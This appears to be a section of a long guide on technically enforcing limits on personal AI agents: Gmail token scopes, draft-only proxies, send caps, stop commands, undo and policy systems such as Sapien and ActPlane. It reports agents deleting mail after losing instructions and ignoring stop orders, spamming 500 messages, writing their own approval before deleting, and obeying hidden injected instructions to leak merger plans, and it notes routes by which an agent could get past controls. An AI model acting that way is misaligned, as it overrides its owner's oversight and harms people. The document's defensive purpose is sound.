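A block on a tool call can depend on the call's details and include a reason. OpenClaw's developers give the example of a plugin for an agent that several people share in a Discord channel. Maintainers can have the agent react and reply to messages, but the plugin blocks any other kind of message they request and tells the model that the owner is needed. Hiding the message tool would also prevent the replies.

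A stricter setting, `tools.gatewayPolicy`, lets the owner list exact tool names and, for tools that can do several things, the permitted actions. The harness shows the model only what is listed. It checks each call again just before running it, after any plugins have run, and blocks the call if a plugin has turned a permitted request into a forbidden one. The setting doesn't cover Codex's own tools or other programs on the machine.

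### What read-only access permits

A tool policy works only inside the harness, so a command that contacts Gmail directly can bypass it. Limits on the account's credentials still apply to such a command, because Google's servers enforce them on every request made with those credentials.

When an owner connects an agent to Gmail, Google issues an access token, which works like a key. Each token has one or more scopes, the permissions that the owner agreed to. Google publishes the full list, and these are the scopes that matter most for a personal agent:

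| Scope | What it permits | Can it send? |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Viewing labels and headers, but not the body of a message | No |
| `gmail.readonly` | Viewing messages and settings | No |
| `gmail.send` | Sending email | Yes |
| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending email | Yes |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, composing and sending, but not permanent deletion that skips the trash | Yes |
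| `mail.google.com` | Everything, including permanent deletion | Yes |

Read-only access would have been enough for the job Summer Yue gave her agent in February. With only a `gmail.readonly` token, the agent could have searched her inbox and suggested deletions, but Google would have rejected every attempt to archive or trash a message. It wouldn't have mattered that the agent was using shell commands or had lost her instruction. After seeing the suggested deletions, Yue would have had to delete the mail herself or grant wider access.

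This protection depends on the agent having no other way in, such as a browser that is signed in to Gmail.

An agent with read-only access can still do harm with what it reads. An inbox contains medical letters and password-reset links, and an agent that can't send email may still be able to paste them into a chat.

### Drafts without sending

Many owners would like an agent that writes drafts and leaves the sending to them. Google's permissions can't provide this, because no scope lets an agent write drafts without also letting it send email.

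Any token that lets an agent create a draft through Gmail's programming interface also lets it send that draft. Google's *Method* pages for creating a draft and for sending an existing one list the same three scopes, any one of which is enough: `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` and `mail.google.com`.

The owner needs a proxy, a separate program between the agent and Gmail. The proxy has to keep the token where the agent can't read it, and offer an operation for creating drafts but none for sending them. It also has to write the full request to Google, including the web address. The address for creating a draft ends in `/drafts`, and the one for sending it ends in `/drafts/send`. If the agent wrote the address and the proxy only attached the token, the agent could send the draft by adding `/send`.

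*Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, calls this stricter design a sealed tool endpoint. The agent chooses a tool and fills in its parameters, and a separate process does everything else. McKerchar found no single project that provides the full design.

One server in the Glama directory has a single tool, which creates Gmail drafts. Its documentation specifies a token with `gmail.compose` and "never `gmail.send`", but this makes little difference because `gmail.compose` also permits sending. The owner can pass the token with each call or store it in an environment variable. Passing it with each call puts it in the model's context if the model makes the call. Storing it in an environment variable is safe only if the agent can't read the server's environment, and an agent with shell access on the same machine may be able to.

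A proxy that limits an agent to drafting email also has to block other ways of contacting people. Conare's *Hardened Google Workspace MCP Server* describes one that can create email drafts and calendar events but can't send mail, add attendees to an event or share files outside the owner's organisation. Without the last two restrictions, the agent could still reach a stranger through a calendar invitation or a shared file.

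For a time, Google ran its own draft-only proxy. In August 2026, Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed nine tools, including `create_draft` but none that could send mail, even though the setup asked for `gmail.compose`, which also permits sending. Google made its Workspace servers generally available on 24 November. Two days later, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reported that sending, replying and forwarding were still reserved for partner companies. The next day, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that they had been added. By early December, Google's configuration page listed 30 tools, including `send_message`, `reply` and `forward`.

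An owner who set up this server in August so that an agent could only write drafts may now have an agent that can send messages. An allow list would have blocked `send_message`, but a deny list written in August wouldn't have included it because the tool didn't exist yet.

Google's server has the agent's application show the user an approval form before a sensitive action such as sending an email, subject to settings that the user or an administrator controls. Google provides a second server address with fewer tools for applications that can't show the form.

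From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require AI agents to use these servers. Smith points out that agents will still be able to send requests directly to Gmail's older interface, but at a lower rate and in breach of the terms. The new rule gives developers a reason to use the server with the approval form, but it won't stop an agent with a token from bypassing the server.

### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

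Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using the AI agent OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. At first it emailed him a news digest each morning. He then gave it access to iMessage. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and spammed other contacts.

The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* carries the full Bloomberg article, which gives no technical cause. Boyd called the software "dangerous" and added his own security patches to its code. Steinberger, OpenClaw's developer, replied that the project was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks. He blamed most security breaches on users who hadn't read the guidelines.

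Nobody needs to know the cause to see how a limit on sending would have helped. A recipient allowlist is a list of the people an agent may write to. An hourly cap limits how many messages it can send. A plugin in the harness could apply both:

```
before each message:
    if any recipient is not on the list, block it
    count the recipients of all messages sent in the last 60 minutes
    if this message would bring the count above 10, block it
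```

Suppose the agent tried to send 540 messages at a steady rate over three hours, 500 to Boyd and his wife and 40 to other people. The 40 messages and the three hours are invented, since Bloomberg reports neither figure.

| Limit | Messages to Boyd and his wife | Messages to other contacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 40 |
| Allowlist with only the couple on it | 500 | 0 |
| Cap of 10 an hour | About 28 | About 2 |
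| Both | At most 30 | 0 |

The allowlist would have blocked every message to people outside the household, but the couple would still have received 500 messages. The cap would have cut the total to 30, though some of those could have gone to a client or a former partner. The split in the third row assumes that the agent mixed its recipients evenly. If it had started with the other contacts, all ten messages in the first hour could have gone to them.

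Under an hourly cap, the most messages a faulty agent can send is roughly the hourly limit multiplied by the number of hours before someone notices. With a cap of 10 an hour, an agent that goes wrong at the start of an eight-hour night can send 80 messages by morning. Adding a cap of 20 a day would reduce that to 20.

The plugin should count recipients rather than messages, because otherwise one message to a group of 100 people counts as one. It should count over the last 60 minutes, because a counter that resets on the hour would allow ten messages at 9:59 and ten more at 10:00. It should also save the count to disk so that restarting the program doesn't reset it.

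PolicyLayer, which sells a service that checks agents' tool calls, offers hourly caps for Google Workspace for agents caught in loops. It suggests ten calls an hour to limit an agent to ten modifications, but one of the tools this cap covers is called `bulk_operations`, so ten calls could presumably change far more than ten items.

A cap can also block messages the owner wants. Ten an hour is too few for an agent inviting 25 people to a birthday party, and an agent that has used up its allowance on useless messages can't send an urgent one until the hour is up. An allowlist likewise blocks messages to people the owner forgot to include, although it can be made less strict. Glama's *Gmail Elicitation System Test Suite* describes a mail tool that sends to trusted recipients without asking and requests confirmation for anyone else.

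### Where OpenClaw lets an agent send

OpenClaw doesn't confine the message tool to one conversation or service by default, so a request made in Telegram can lead to a message on WhatsApp. To prevent this, OpenClaw advises owners to configure its cross-provider messaging restrictions, which can confine the agent to the current service or conversation.

An owner who doesn't need outbound messages can deny the `message` tool. The agent should still be able to answer in the chat, because the harness delivers its final reply. However, OpenClaw also has a `conversations_send` tool, which belongs to a different group and stays available when the owner denies only `message`.

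As a middle option, the owner could use the `gatewayPolicy` setting to permit replies and reactions but no other kind of message. The setting filters by action, not recipient, so a rule about particular people still needs a plugin.

According to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, its existing allowlists for chat services control whose messages can reach the agent. They are easy to mistake for lists of permitted recipients. If an owner puts only family members on one, strangers can't give the agent orders, but the agent can still write to strangers.

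### Sandboxes and network rules

OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that runs tool calls in a container, separate from the rest of the owner's machine. Commands that the owner has given elevated access run outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox and enforces the rules from outside the agent. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?*, updated in April 2026, describes a policy file that NemoClaw applies when it creates the sandbox. The file sets which folders the agent can use and which servers it can contact. By default, the agent can contact the servers of Anthropic, GitHub, Telegram and OpenClaw, among others.

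During setup, the owner chooses one of three tiers. "Restricted" gives minimal access. "Balanced", the default, adds access to sources of software and AI models, and to the search engine Brave. "Open" also permits Slack, Discord, Jira and Outlook. If the owner approves a connection to any other server, the approval lasts for the session. To make it permanent, the owner must edit the policy file and run the setup again.

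These rules protect the owner's files and can stop the agent from uploading data to an unknown site. But once the policy permits the mail server, it permits every email sent through it, regardless of what the email says, who receives it, or how many the agent has already sent. If Boyd's agent had been sending through Telegram, NemoClaw's default rules would have let all its messages out.

McKerchar likewise says that sandboxes in general offer no protection against misuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its work.

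Network rules are much more useful when combined with a proxy. The owner can leave Gmail off the permitted list and allow only the address of a draft-only proxy that runs outside the sandbox. A script or an unfamiliar command-line program then can't reach Gmail directly, and the proxy doesn't send email.

### What an owner gives up when an agent can't send

McKerchar warns that strict network lists make an agent less useful, since it can't research a question if it can reach only a few sites. Taking away its ability to send messages limits it less. The agent can still search, sort, summarise and write, and the owner sends the result.

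Having to send each of the agent's messages by hand adds little work if the owner would want to read them first anyway. If an agent writes 20 replies a day and each takes 20 seconds to open, skim and send, the owner spends just under seven minutes a day. The requirement is a bigger drawback for messages that need no checking, such as confirming a dental appointment, and for those that can't wait. An agent that notices a cancelled flight at 3:00 am can draft an email to the hotel, but the hotel won't receive it until the owner wakes up and sends it.

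Some of the awkwardness of draft-only agents came from limits in their tools. In late November, Smith noted that Google's server couldn't edit a draft, so an agent asked to revise one had to create a second and leave the first in place. Google has since added a tool for updating drafts.

When Claude gained the ability to send from Gmail in August 2026, TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* described users as divided over whether they want an agent to send email at all.

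An owner can set different permissions for different recipients. For example, an agent could be allowed to send the owner's partner up to ten messages an hour, but only to draft messages to anyone else. It could still tell the partner that the owner's train is late. If it malfunctioned as Boyd's did, the partner would get at most ten strange messages an hour, and nobody else would get any.

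## Dry runs, drafts, stop commands and undo

Permissions determine in advance what an agent can do. An owner can also review a particular action before it happens, stop it partway through, or undo it afterwards.

### Asking for a dry run and enforcing one

In a dry run, the agent shows what it would do without changing anything. Summer Yue asked for one by instructing her agent to suggest deletions and wait, so the dry run depended on the model following that instruction.

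`gog`, the program her agent used to reach Gmail, has a `--dry-run` option that shows a planned change without making it. Under the instructions for `gog` on SkillsMP, a directory of add-on skills for agents, the model should use this option first wherever a command supports it. This is still a written limit, because the model writes the command, and if it leaves the option out, `gog` makes the change.

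Some tools make a dry run the default. jerus-org's *cull-gmail 0.1.9*, a program for clearing out old Gmail messages, does a dry run of its rules unless the command includes `--execute`. Forgetting the option is harmless, but an agent that writes its own commands can add it.

A dry run is enforced only if something other than the model controls whether the tool can write. The release notes for OpenClaw's *gogcli v0.31.0* describe a `--readonly` setting that stops `gog` from sending Google any request that would change something. The owner can switch it on for every command by setting the environment variable `GOG_READONLY=1`, but an agent with a shell may be able to unset the variable.

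Two other arrangements are harder for the agent to undo. OpenClaw's *gogcli* (2026) explains that `gog` can run as an MCP server that has no general shell and is read-only until someone authorises particular changes. If the owner also denies the agent's `exec` tool, the model has no command line on which to alter the setting. The owner can also build a copy of `gog` with the restrictions fixed inside it. A test in *safety profiles* gives a read-only copy a command to send an email, along with an option that would normally enable sending, and the command should fail before `gog` contacts Google. The restricted copy protects the mailbox only if the agent can't install an ordinary copy and use the same login.

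A dry-run option also has to work correctly in each command. In August 2026, OpenClaw's *gogcli v0.38.1* (2026) stopped dry runs of attachment downloads from fetching messages or writing files. An earlier release, OpenClaw's *gogcli v0.34.1*, fixed a bug in which dry runs ended before `gog` had checked whether the account was allowed to send. With that bug, a preview could look fine even though the real command would have failed. A read-only setting is less prone to such mistakes because it checks the request itself, but it doesn't produce a plan for the owner to read.

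### Approving a list of 200 messages

For the overfull inbox, the owner needs a plan that stays the same between approval and deletion. A small program could do it like this:

```
before approval:
    search the inbox once and save the IDs of 200 messages
    show the owner the sender, subject and date of each
after approval:
    for each saved ID:
        if the owner has starred or answered the message since, skip it
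        otherwise move it to the trash and record the ID
```

The program never searches again, so it can change only the 200 messages on the list. This limits the agent too only if the agent has read-only access to the mailbox and the program holds the credential that allows changes.

An easy mistake with a dry run is to save the search instead of its results. An example on skills.sh, another directory of skills, searches for up to 200 conversations older than 30 days and previews a change to each. To apply the change, the user runs the same line again without `--dry-run`. This repeats the search, so it can change conversations that weren't in the preview.

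Suppose 260 conversations match on Monday, and the owner looks through the newest 200 and approves them on Wednesday. By then, another 12 have passed the 30-day mark. Gmail lists the newest first, so the second search includes those 12, which the owner hasn't reviewed, and leaves out 12 that the owner approved. The count is still 200, so nothing looks wrong. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

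Saving conversation IDs would fix the search, but new replies in old conversations could still end up in the trash. If an airline replies in one of them on Tuesday, moving the whole conversation to the trash on Wednesday also moves the new reply. The program above avoids this by saving the IDs of individual messages.

### Lobster workflows

OpenClaw's *Lobster* describes a workflow runner that carries out a fixed series of steps, halts for approval and returns a token for resuming later. Its example for sorting an inbox lists the mail, categorises it, waits for approval, and then applies the changes to the saved output of the categorising step. Because the workflow doesn't rely on the model's context for the list or the approval condition, a compaction between approval and the final step can't alter either.

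The documentation from May 2026 also contains a shorter example that could cause two problems for an owner who copies it. It limits the preview to five items, so someone approving 200 deletions would see only five of them. It also puts the command `inbox apply` before the approval step. The command names are placeholders, and this one may only prepare the changes, but if an owner replaces it with a command that acts immediately, the mail would move before the approval prompt appeared.

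The approval can also pass through the model. According to Lobster instructions on Remote OpenClaw, the model shows the prompt to the user and, if the user agrees, calls Lobster again with `approve: true`. The call contains no proof that the user agreed. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, one agent wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. The same mistake here would approve the whole list.

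Lobster can require approval from a particular person, or from someone other than the person who started the workflow. According to OpenClaw's README for the project, the approver's identity comes from an environment variable, so the check is useful only if the agent can't set that variable. A simpler safeguard would be a plugin that pauses every Lobster `resume` call until the owner confirms it by pressing a button that the model can't press.

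Lobster is off until the owner enables it, and it isn't available to sandboxed agents. By default, it aborts a workflow after 20 seconds. Trashing 200 messages could take longer, which would leave the job half done, so the owner may need to raise the limit.

### Drafts for review

A draft is a dry run of a message. The owner opens it in Gmail, reads the full text and presses send. Unlike a short approval prompt, a draft lets the owner judge the tone and fix a sentence.

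Glama's *Changelog* (2025) records that one Gmail connector made drafts the default in August 2025 and sends directly only if the owner turns on a separate setting. After Yue's accident, a user, veteranbv, proposed a similar option for `gog` in *feat(gmail): add --gmail-no-send flag for agent safety*, arguing that an agent could lose an instruction not to send just as Yue's lost its instruction not to delete. The proposed option blocks `gog`'s two direct send commands, its command for sending an existing draft and its bulk auto-reply. The error message points the agent to the command for creating a draft. `gog` now has this option.

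The proposal's claim that sending becomes "impossible, full stop" is too strong. Automatic forwarding, filters and holiday replies keep working by design, and some of these can send mail from the account. The proposal also doesn't restrict other programs that use the same credential.

Drafts can become outdated before they are sent. If the agent drafts an answer at 3:00 am and a colleague settles the question at 8:00, the owner should reread the conversation before sending the draft. The owner should also send it personally instead of replying "looks good, send it", because an agent that can send messages could change the text after the owner has read it.

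The same approach works for public posts. An agent that writes a blog can save each post to a folder while the owner keeps the publishing login. OpenClaw has a hook named `message_sending` that can cancel messages OpenClaw itself delivers, so a plugin could keep the text for review. The hook wouldn't catch a post the agent made through a browser or a shell command.

### Why a typed "stop" may not stop the agent

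OpenClaw's harness compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases. If the message matches, the harness aborts the run without involving the model. A stop request that doesn't match is treated as ordinary text, and whether the run stops depends on how the model responds to it.

OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that in February 2026, before this code change, the harness recognised only `/stop` and six single words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". It queued anything else as an ordinary message. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a related project's copy of OpenClaw's January documentation, gives the default queue setting as `collect`, which held new messages until the current run had finished. Yue's version and settings aren't known, but if she had that default, her orders to stop couldn't have reached the model while it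 was still deleting.

OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.2.24 on 25 February, two days after Willison quoted Yue's account. The update added about a dozen English stop phrases, including all three orders her agent had ignored. In the release notes, OpenClaw also announced stop words in other languages and support for punctuation at the end, such as "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" The notes don't mention Yue, but the phrases match hers so closely that her experience very probably prompted the change.

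The message still has to match a phrase exactly. "Please stop" works, but "stop deleting my email" doesn't, because the harness can't distinguish an emergency from a change to the task in a longer sentence. The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes "halt" and no longer includes "wait". An owner in a hurry is better off typing only "stop".

Ordinary messages now reach the model sooner because of a new default, `steer`, which Realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026) dates to 29 April. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, any tool already running finishes, and the model receives the new message before its next decision. The harness may skip calls waiting to run, but not calls running in parallel. A single command that deletes mail in a loop would therefore run to the end.

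The owner can choose `interrupt` instead, which makes any new message abort the run. This is safer for someone who might panic and type the wrong phrase, but a harmless addition such as "check the spam folder too" would also abort the run.

### Stopping the run, the process or the account access

When the harness recognises a stop command, it aborts the current run, cancels queued messages and stops any sub-agents the run started. It cancels the queue first so that waiting work doesn't start as the current run ends.

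If the agent has started a deletion script with `exec` and left it running in the background, the owner has to deal with the script separately. OpenClaw's documentation advises asking the agent to kill it, but that means relying on the model again just after having to stop the agent. Someone at the computer can kill the script directly.

The command `/stop` ends only the current run, while `openclaw gateway stop` shuts down the whole OpenClaw process. According to a guide from All Things How, users often confuse the two. OpenClaw also ignores `/stop` from senders who aren't on its list of permitted users, according to the same guide, so an owner should test the command from their own phone before an emergency.

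When OpenClaw restarts after an orderly shutdown, it sends a message to any session that was still running, telling it to resume its work. It doesn't resume work that was explicitly stopped, so an owner who wants to restart a misbehaving agent should send `/stop` first.

If the owner revokes the agent's credential, Google rejects further requests made with it, whether they come from the agent, a background script or a forgotten second copy of the program. The owner can revoke it from a phone, through the Google account's security settings, without access to the computer that runs the agent.

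| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat message | Nothing, unless the model decides to stop | The running command, or the whole job |
| `/stop` or a listed phrase | The current run, its queue and its sub-agents | Background processes |
| Shutting down OpenClaw | The harness and all its runs | Separate programs, and the job itself after a restart |
| Revoking the credential | Further requests made with that credential | Other accounts, and a browser that is signed in |

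None of these recalls an action that has already gone through. The documentation for *Panic Stop*, the emergency stop in another agent called GoClaw, lists network requests already sent among its limitations.

### Which actions an owner can undo

| Action | How to reverse it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving in Gmail | Return the message to the inbox | No deadline |
| Moving to the trash in Gmail | Restore the message | 30 days |
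| Permanent deletion | Usually impossible for the owner | None |
| Sending an email | Impossible once it has gone out | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail's own apps, none for an agent sending through Gmail's programming interface |
| Posting in public | Delete or correct the post, but not the copies | None |

Archiving does the least damage. Nylas' *archive old emails cli* explains that archiving in Gmail only removes the inbox label, and the message stays in the account. But if an agent archives 200 messages in an account that already holds 8,000 archived ones, the 200 are hard to find again because nothing marks them. A saved list of message IDs solves this, so the plan the owner approved can also serve as the undo list.

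In Gmail, the owner can recover trashed messages for 30 days. On Microsoft Exchange, which many workplaces use, the period depends on the administrator's settings, according to Nylas' *delete emails from terminal*. Yue's agent was trashing and archiving mail, so she could probably have recovered most of it. Recovery from the trash works only if the owner notices in time, and even then a message may be restored too late to be useful, such as an invitation to an interview that has already taken place.

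A tool can make sure the owner always has this month to recover deleted mail. The mail program `gmcli` has no command for permanent deletion and doesn't request the Gmail permission that would allow it, according to its page on PyPI, a library of Python software. So even a bug in the program can't permanently delete mail. The owner doesn't have to approve anything to get this protection, and clearing the inbox works just as well.

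Nothing comparable exists for a sent email. The agent can send a correction, but the recipient still has the original. A public post is easier to remove, but strangers may have copied it before the owner sees it. The agent MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh stayed online even after the agent apologised.

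## Turning an owner's wishes into rules software can check

Software can stop an email before it goes out only if someone has turned the owner's ordinary sentence into conditions that code can test.

### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose an owner tells the agent, "Do not email anyone outside my family about my health." As an enforced limit, the sentence could become:

```
before each email:
    collect every address in the To, Cc and Bcc fields
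    if all of them are on the family list, let the email go
    if the subject, body or attachments concern the owner's health, block it
    otherwise, let the email go
```

| Part of the sentence | What the check needs | How it can be settled |
|---|---|---|
| "email" | The name of every tool that can send mail | By code, once someone has listed the tools |
| "anyone outside my family" | The recipients' addresses and a list of relatives | By code, once the owner has written the list |
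| "about my health" | The meaning of the text | By the judgement of a person or a model |

The topic of a message is the difficult part to check. A filter for words such as "hospital" would miss "the results came back and they're not great" and would block a message about a friend's new job as a nurse.

Code doesn't have to judge what a text says if it tracks where the information came from. The harness could label everything that arrives from the clinic's address, then block email to outsiders once labelled material is in the context. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes a similar check, which uses the sender, the recipient, the task and the data's labels to decide without a model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a similar approach with secret files and an email tool. Hidden instructions told the agent to send merger plans to an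 attacker. Without enforcement, the agent sent them in every trial. Under each of three enforced configurations, it sent them in none of the five trials. Five trials is very few, but more would probably give the same result because the check follows fixed rules.

Labels are imprecise, though. Once a model has read the clinic's email, software can't tell which of its later sentences draw on that email, so the harness has to treat all of them as possibly medical. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this as an open problem. If an owner asks the agent to go through the whole inbox, it might be unable to email anyone outside the family for the rest of the session.

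Writing the rule as code also exposes a gap in the owner's sentence, because the family list doesn't include the owner's doctor. A model following the written limit would probably still answer the surgery about an appointment, but the code would block that reply until someone added the surgery's address.

Even a correct rule can lose detail on its way to the system that applies it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records both the content and the recipient, but the credential made from it carries only a general permission to send mail, so the mail service would also accept a message to Bob. They express the requirement as

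α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E is everything those controls allow to happen. The function α restates those effects in the policy's terms. The controls must therefore allow only what the policy permits. Gmail's `gmail.send` permission can't restrict who receives an email, so the harness or a proxy must check emails against the health rule.

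### Sapien writes a policy for each task

Most owners won't write rules like these, and no fixed set of rules suits an agent whose tasks keep changing. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, point out that whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email says, what the user is trying to do and whether the account is for work. They propose that a model write a policy for each task just before the task begins.

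Both of them also worked on Sapien, a system from October 2026 that develops the idea. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe how it would handle a request such as "Pay my Acme invoice":

1. Before the agent starts, a model receives the request and the documentation for the agent's tools. It sees no emails or web pages, so hostile text in them can't influence the policy. The model drafts a policy, then corrects the draft against a checklist.
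2. The policy sets out which tool calls the agent may make, in what order and under what conditions. Here, the agent has to read the list of invoices first. It can then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears in the list.
3. Each time the agent proposes a call, Sapien compares it with the policy and with the calls made so far. If the call fits, the harness runs it and Sapien keeps the result for later checks.
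4. If the call doesn't fit, Sapien returns a refusal to the agent, with the condition that failed, so the agent can correct itself. The owner gets no prompt.

Some requests can't be turned into a complete policy in advance. If the request is "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the list. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence what the agent is allowed to do.

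Other conditions depend on meaning, such as whether an email to Alice faithfully summarises a set of notes. Sapien uses a model to check this with a yes-or-no question about the two texts. If the model answers incorrectly, the other conditions still apply, so a bad summary may reach Alice but no one else.

A policy for Summer Yue's request should have allowed the agent to search and read her inbox but not to delete anything. Because Sapien enforces the policy outside the model, compaction couldn't have removed it. But Yue's agent worked through shell commands, and Sapien works best with narrow tools whose effects are clear from their arguments. In one test, Tiffany and colleagues removed the tool for running Python and required each policy to specify which shell commands the agent could use.

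Sapien suits the health rule less well, because it writes its policy from a single request. If the owner says "tell my manager I'm away on Thursday", the request doesn't include a standing limit the owner set last month. The policy would probably allow the agent to email only the manager, but nothing would check whether the email mentioned the hospital unless the harness added the standing limit to the request.

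### How Sapien performed

Tiffany and colleagues used two existing sets of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short ones involving email, Slack, travel and banking, and Toolathlon has 108 longer ones across 32 applications. The table gives results for four models, but the figures for blocked calls on long tasks come only from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| | Short tasks (AgentDojo) | Long tasks (Toolathlon) |
|---|---|---|
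| Tasks completed | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 than with no policy | 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 with no policy |
| Calls blocked with no attacker present | 54 in 388 runs | 233 in 108 runs |
| Attacks ruled out by Sapien | 93.2–95.2% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Attacks ruled out by a list of permitted tools | 82.7–86.8% | 22.5–35.0% |

Some of the blocked calls may have been mistakes by the agent, so the table doesn't give an exact count of wrongly blocked actions. But when a policy kept the agent from completing a task, it was often because the model that wrote the policy had guessed wrong about data it hadn't seen. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury".

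On the long tasks, the agent got past 84 per cent of the blocks within one retry. Blocks on the short tasks were rarer but did more harm. Only 17 of the 54 were followed by a call that Sapien allowed, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a block failed. Most of those blocks stopped the step that carried out the task, such as sending the email, and the agent had no other way to do it.

Sapien sometimes let the agent do more useful work than a plain list of permitted tools did. In one case, a user asked the agent to carry out an emailed to-do list that included sending a reply. The policy based on permitted tools excluded the email tool as too risky, so the agent couldn't reply. Sapien let it reply, but only to the sender.

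The researchers calculated the attack figures without running live attacks. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no check by a model would give the answer the attacker wanted. These conditions are much harsher than ordinary use, and the figures don't show how often Sapien would catch an honest mistake.

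More than 80 per cent of the attacks that got through depended on the meaning of text. In one scenario, the user wants a summary of interview feedback and the attacker wants a rejection changed to "strong hire". The agent has to write the file either way, and only the words in it differ. Most of the other successful attacks on the long tasks got through because a policy was looser than necessary, for example naming a folder instead of a file.

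A vague request also produces a loose policy. "Handle my inbox" permits many actions, and if the inbox has emails from two people called Bob, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either one.

Sapien makes small jobs slow enough that an owner who wanted a one-line reply sent would notice the wait. The short tasks took 66 to 144 seconds on average, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy.

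### ActPlane puts the checks in the operating system

Sapien checks tool calls, so it can miss what a script does after the agent starts it. ActPlane, from June 2026, applies its rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, have a model write the rules in a small language made for the purpose. A rule to protect an owner's photos would look roughly like this:

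```
source AGENT = exec "openclaw"
rule keep-photos:
    block unlink "/home/ana/Photos/**" if AGENT
    because "Never delete the family photos. Suggest deletions instead."
```

`unlink` is the operating system's name for deleting a file. ActPlane compiles the rule into a check and loads it into the kernel before the agent starts. The check covers the agent and every program it launches, so the agent can't get around it by moving the deletion into a script. The agent can add stricter rules later but can't weaken the ones already loaded.

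Rules can also depend on earlier events. If a program reads a file of passwords, ActPlane attaches a label to that program, and the label spreads to the files it writes and the programs it starts. Another rule can then stop any program with that label from connecting to the internet.

When a rule matches, ActPlane can block the operation, kill the program or only send a notice. It also tells the agent why. In a test on 114 recorded coding sessions that broke a rule, the agent ended up complying in 86 when it was told why, but in only 27 when it was simply refused. ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations either way. It also wrongly interfered in 18 of 76 sessions that had followed the rules, nearly always because the model had written a rule too broadly.

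For workplace and personal-assistant work, the researchers used 361 tasks from a benchmark called OpenAgentSafety. None of the tasks can be completed without harm, such as leaking login details or altering financial records. Before the agent began, a model wrote rules from the task description alone. It produced rules for 303 tasks and found nothing concrete to block in the other 58.

Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of the 361 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of those (74 per cent). It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it, because a rule matched a harmless operation close to the forbidden one.

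The researchers don't report how often the agent completed the task in this test, but that figure would mean little because completing the task is itself harmful. In a separate test on 21 coding tasks, scores for doing what the user asked rose by about ten points with ActPlane, so the rules didn't seem to obstruct the agent's work on those tasks.

The 74 per cent figure probably overstates the protection an owner would get against an agent's mistakes. Every request in the benchmark called for a harmful action, so the model writing the rules could often find the dangerous step in the description. More often, an owner makes a harmless request and the agent goes too far. When Andrew Bird asked about his place on a gym waitlist, nothing in his question would have led a model to write a rule against cancelling other people's bookings.

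The unsafe actions that got through were harmful chat messages, harmful text inside files, and changes made within online services, such as uploads. The last of these is a serious gap for a personal agent, because the owner's mail is on an online service. Like NemoClaw's network rules, the kernel checks can't identify an email's recipient. ActPlane is better suited to protecting files on the owner's machine. It is also built for Linux, so it wouldn't have run directly on the Mac mini that hosted Yue's agent.

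### When the rule itself is wrong

Sapien and ActPlane enforce a badly written policy as strictly as a good one. Suppose a model translates the health sentence into a check on the "To" field alone. If the agent then copies the owner's manager on a message about a scan, the check will let it through, every time. A model that misreads a written limit once may read it correctly another time. But someone can inspect a faulty rule and fix it once, which is much harder to do with a model's tendency to misread.

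Automatic testing catches only some of these errors. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a model turned written requirements into formal access policies, and software checked each policy against a plan generated from the same requirements. All 197 completed policies passed, but 19 of them (nearly one in ten) didn't match the correct policy because the plan itself was wrong.

Separately checking that the rules keep the meaning of the original sentences helps catch errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests a method that translates finished rules back into ordinary language so that a model can compare them with the original sentences. Together with simpler checks, this method found 24 of 31 real errors in meaning and sent 73 of 714 sentences to a person for review. Combining the results of two different models reduced the number of missed errors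 to four.

A model may also translate the same sentence into a different rule each time. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) warns that policies generated at different times or on different devices are likely to vary. For a standing limit, an owner should therefore reuse a rule that works rather than have a new one written for every task.

An owner who can't read code can still test a rule with a few sample emails. The rule should let news of a scan go to a sister but not a manager, and let a note about the budget go to the manager. It should also allow a message to the doctor's surgery, and testing this would reveal that the doctor is missing from the list of allowed recipients. These tests are useful because they come from the owner, so they don't repeat the model's misreading of the owner's wishes.

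### Agents with and without enforcement

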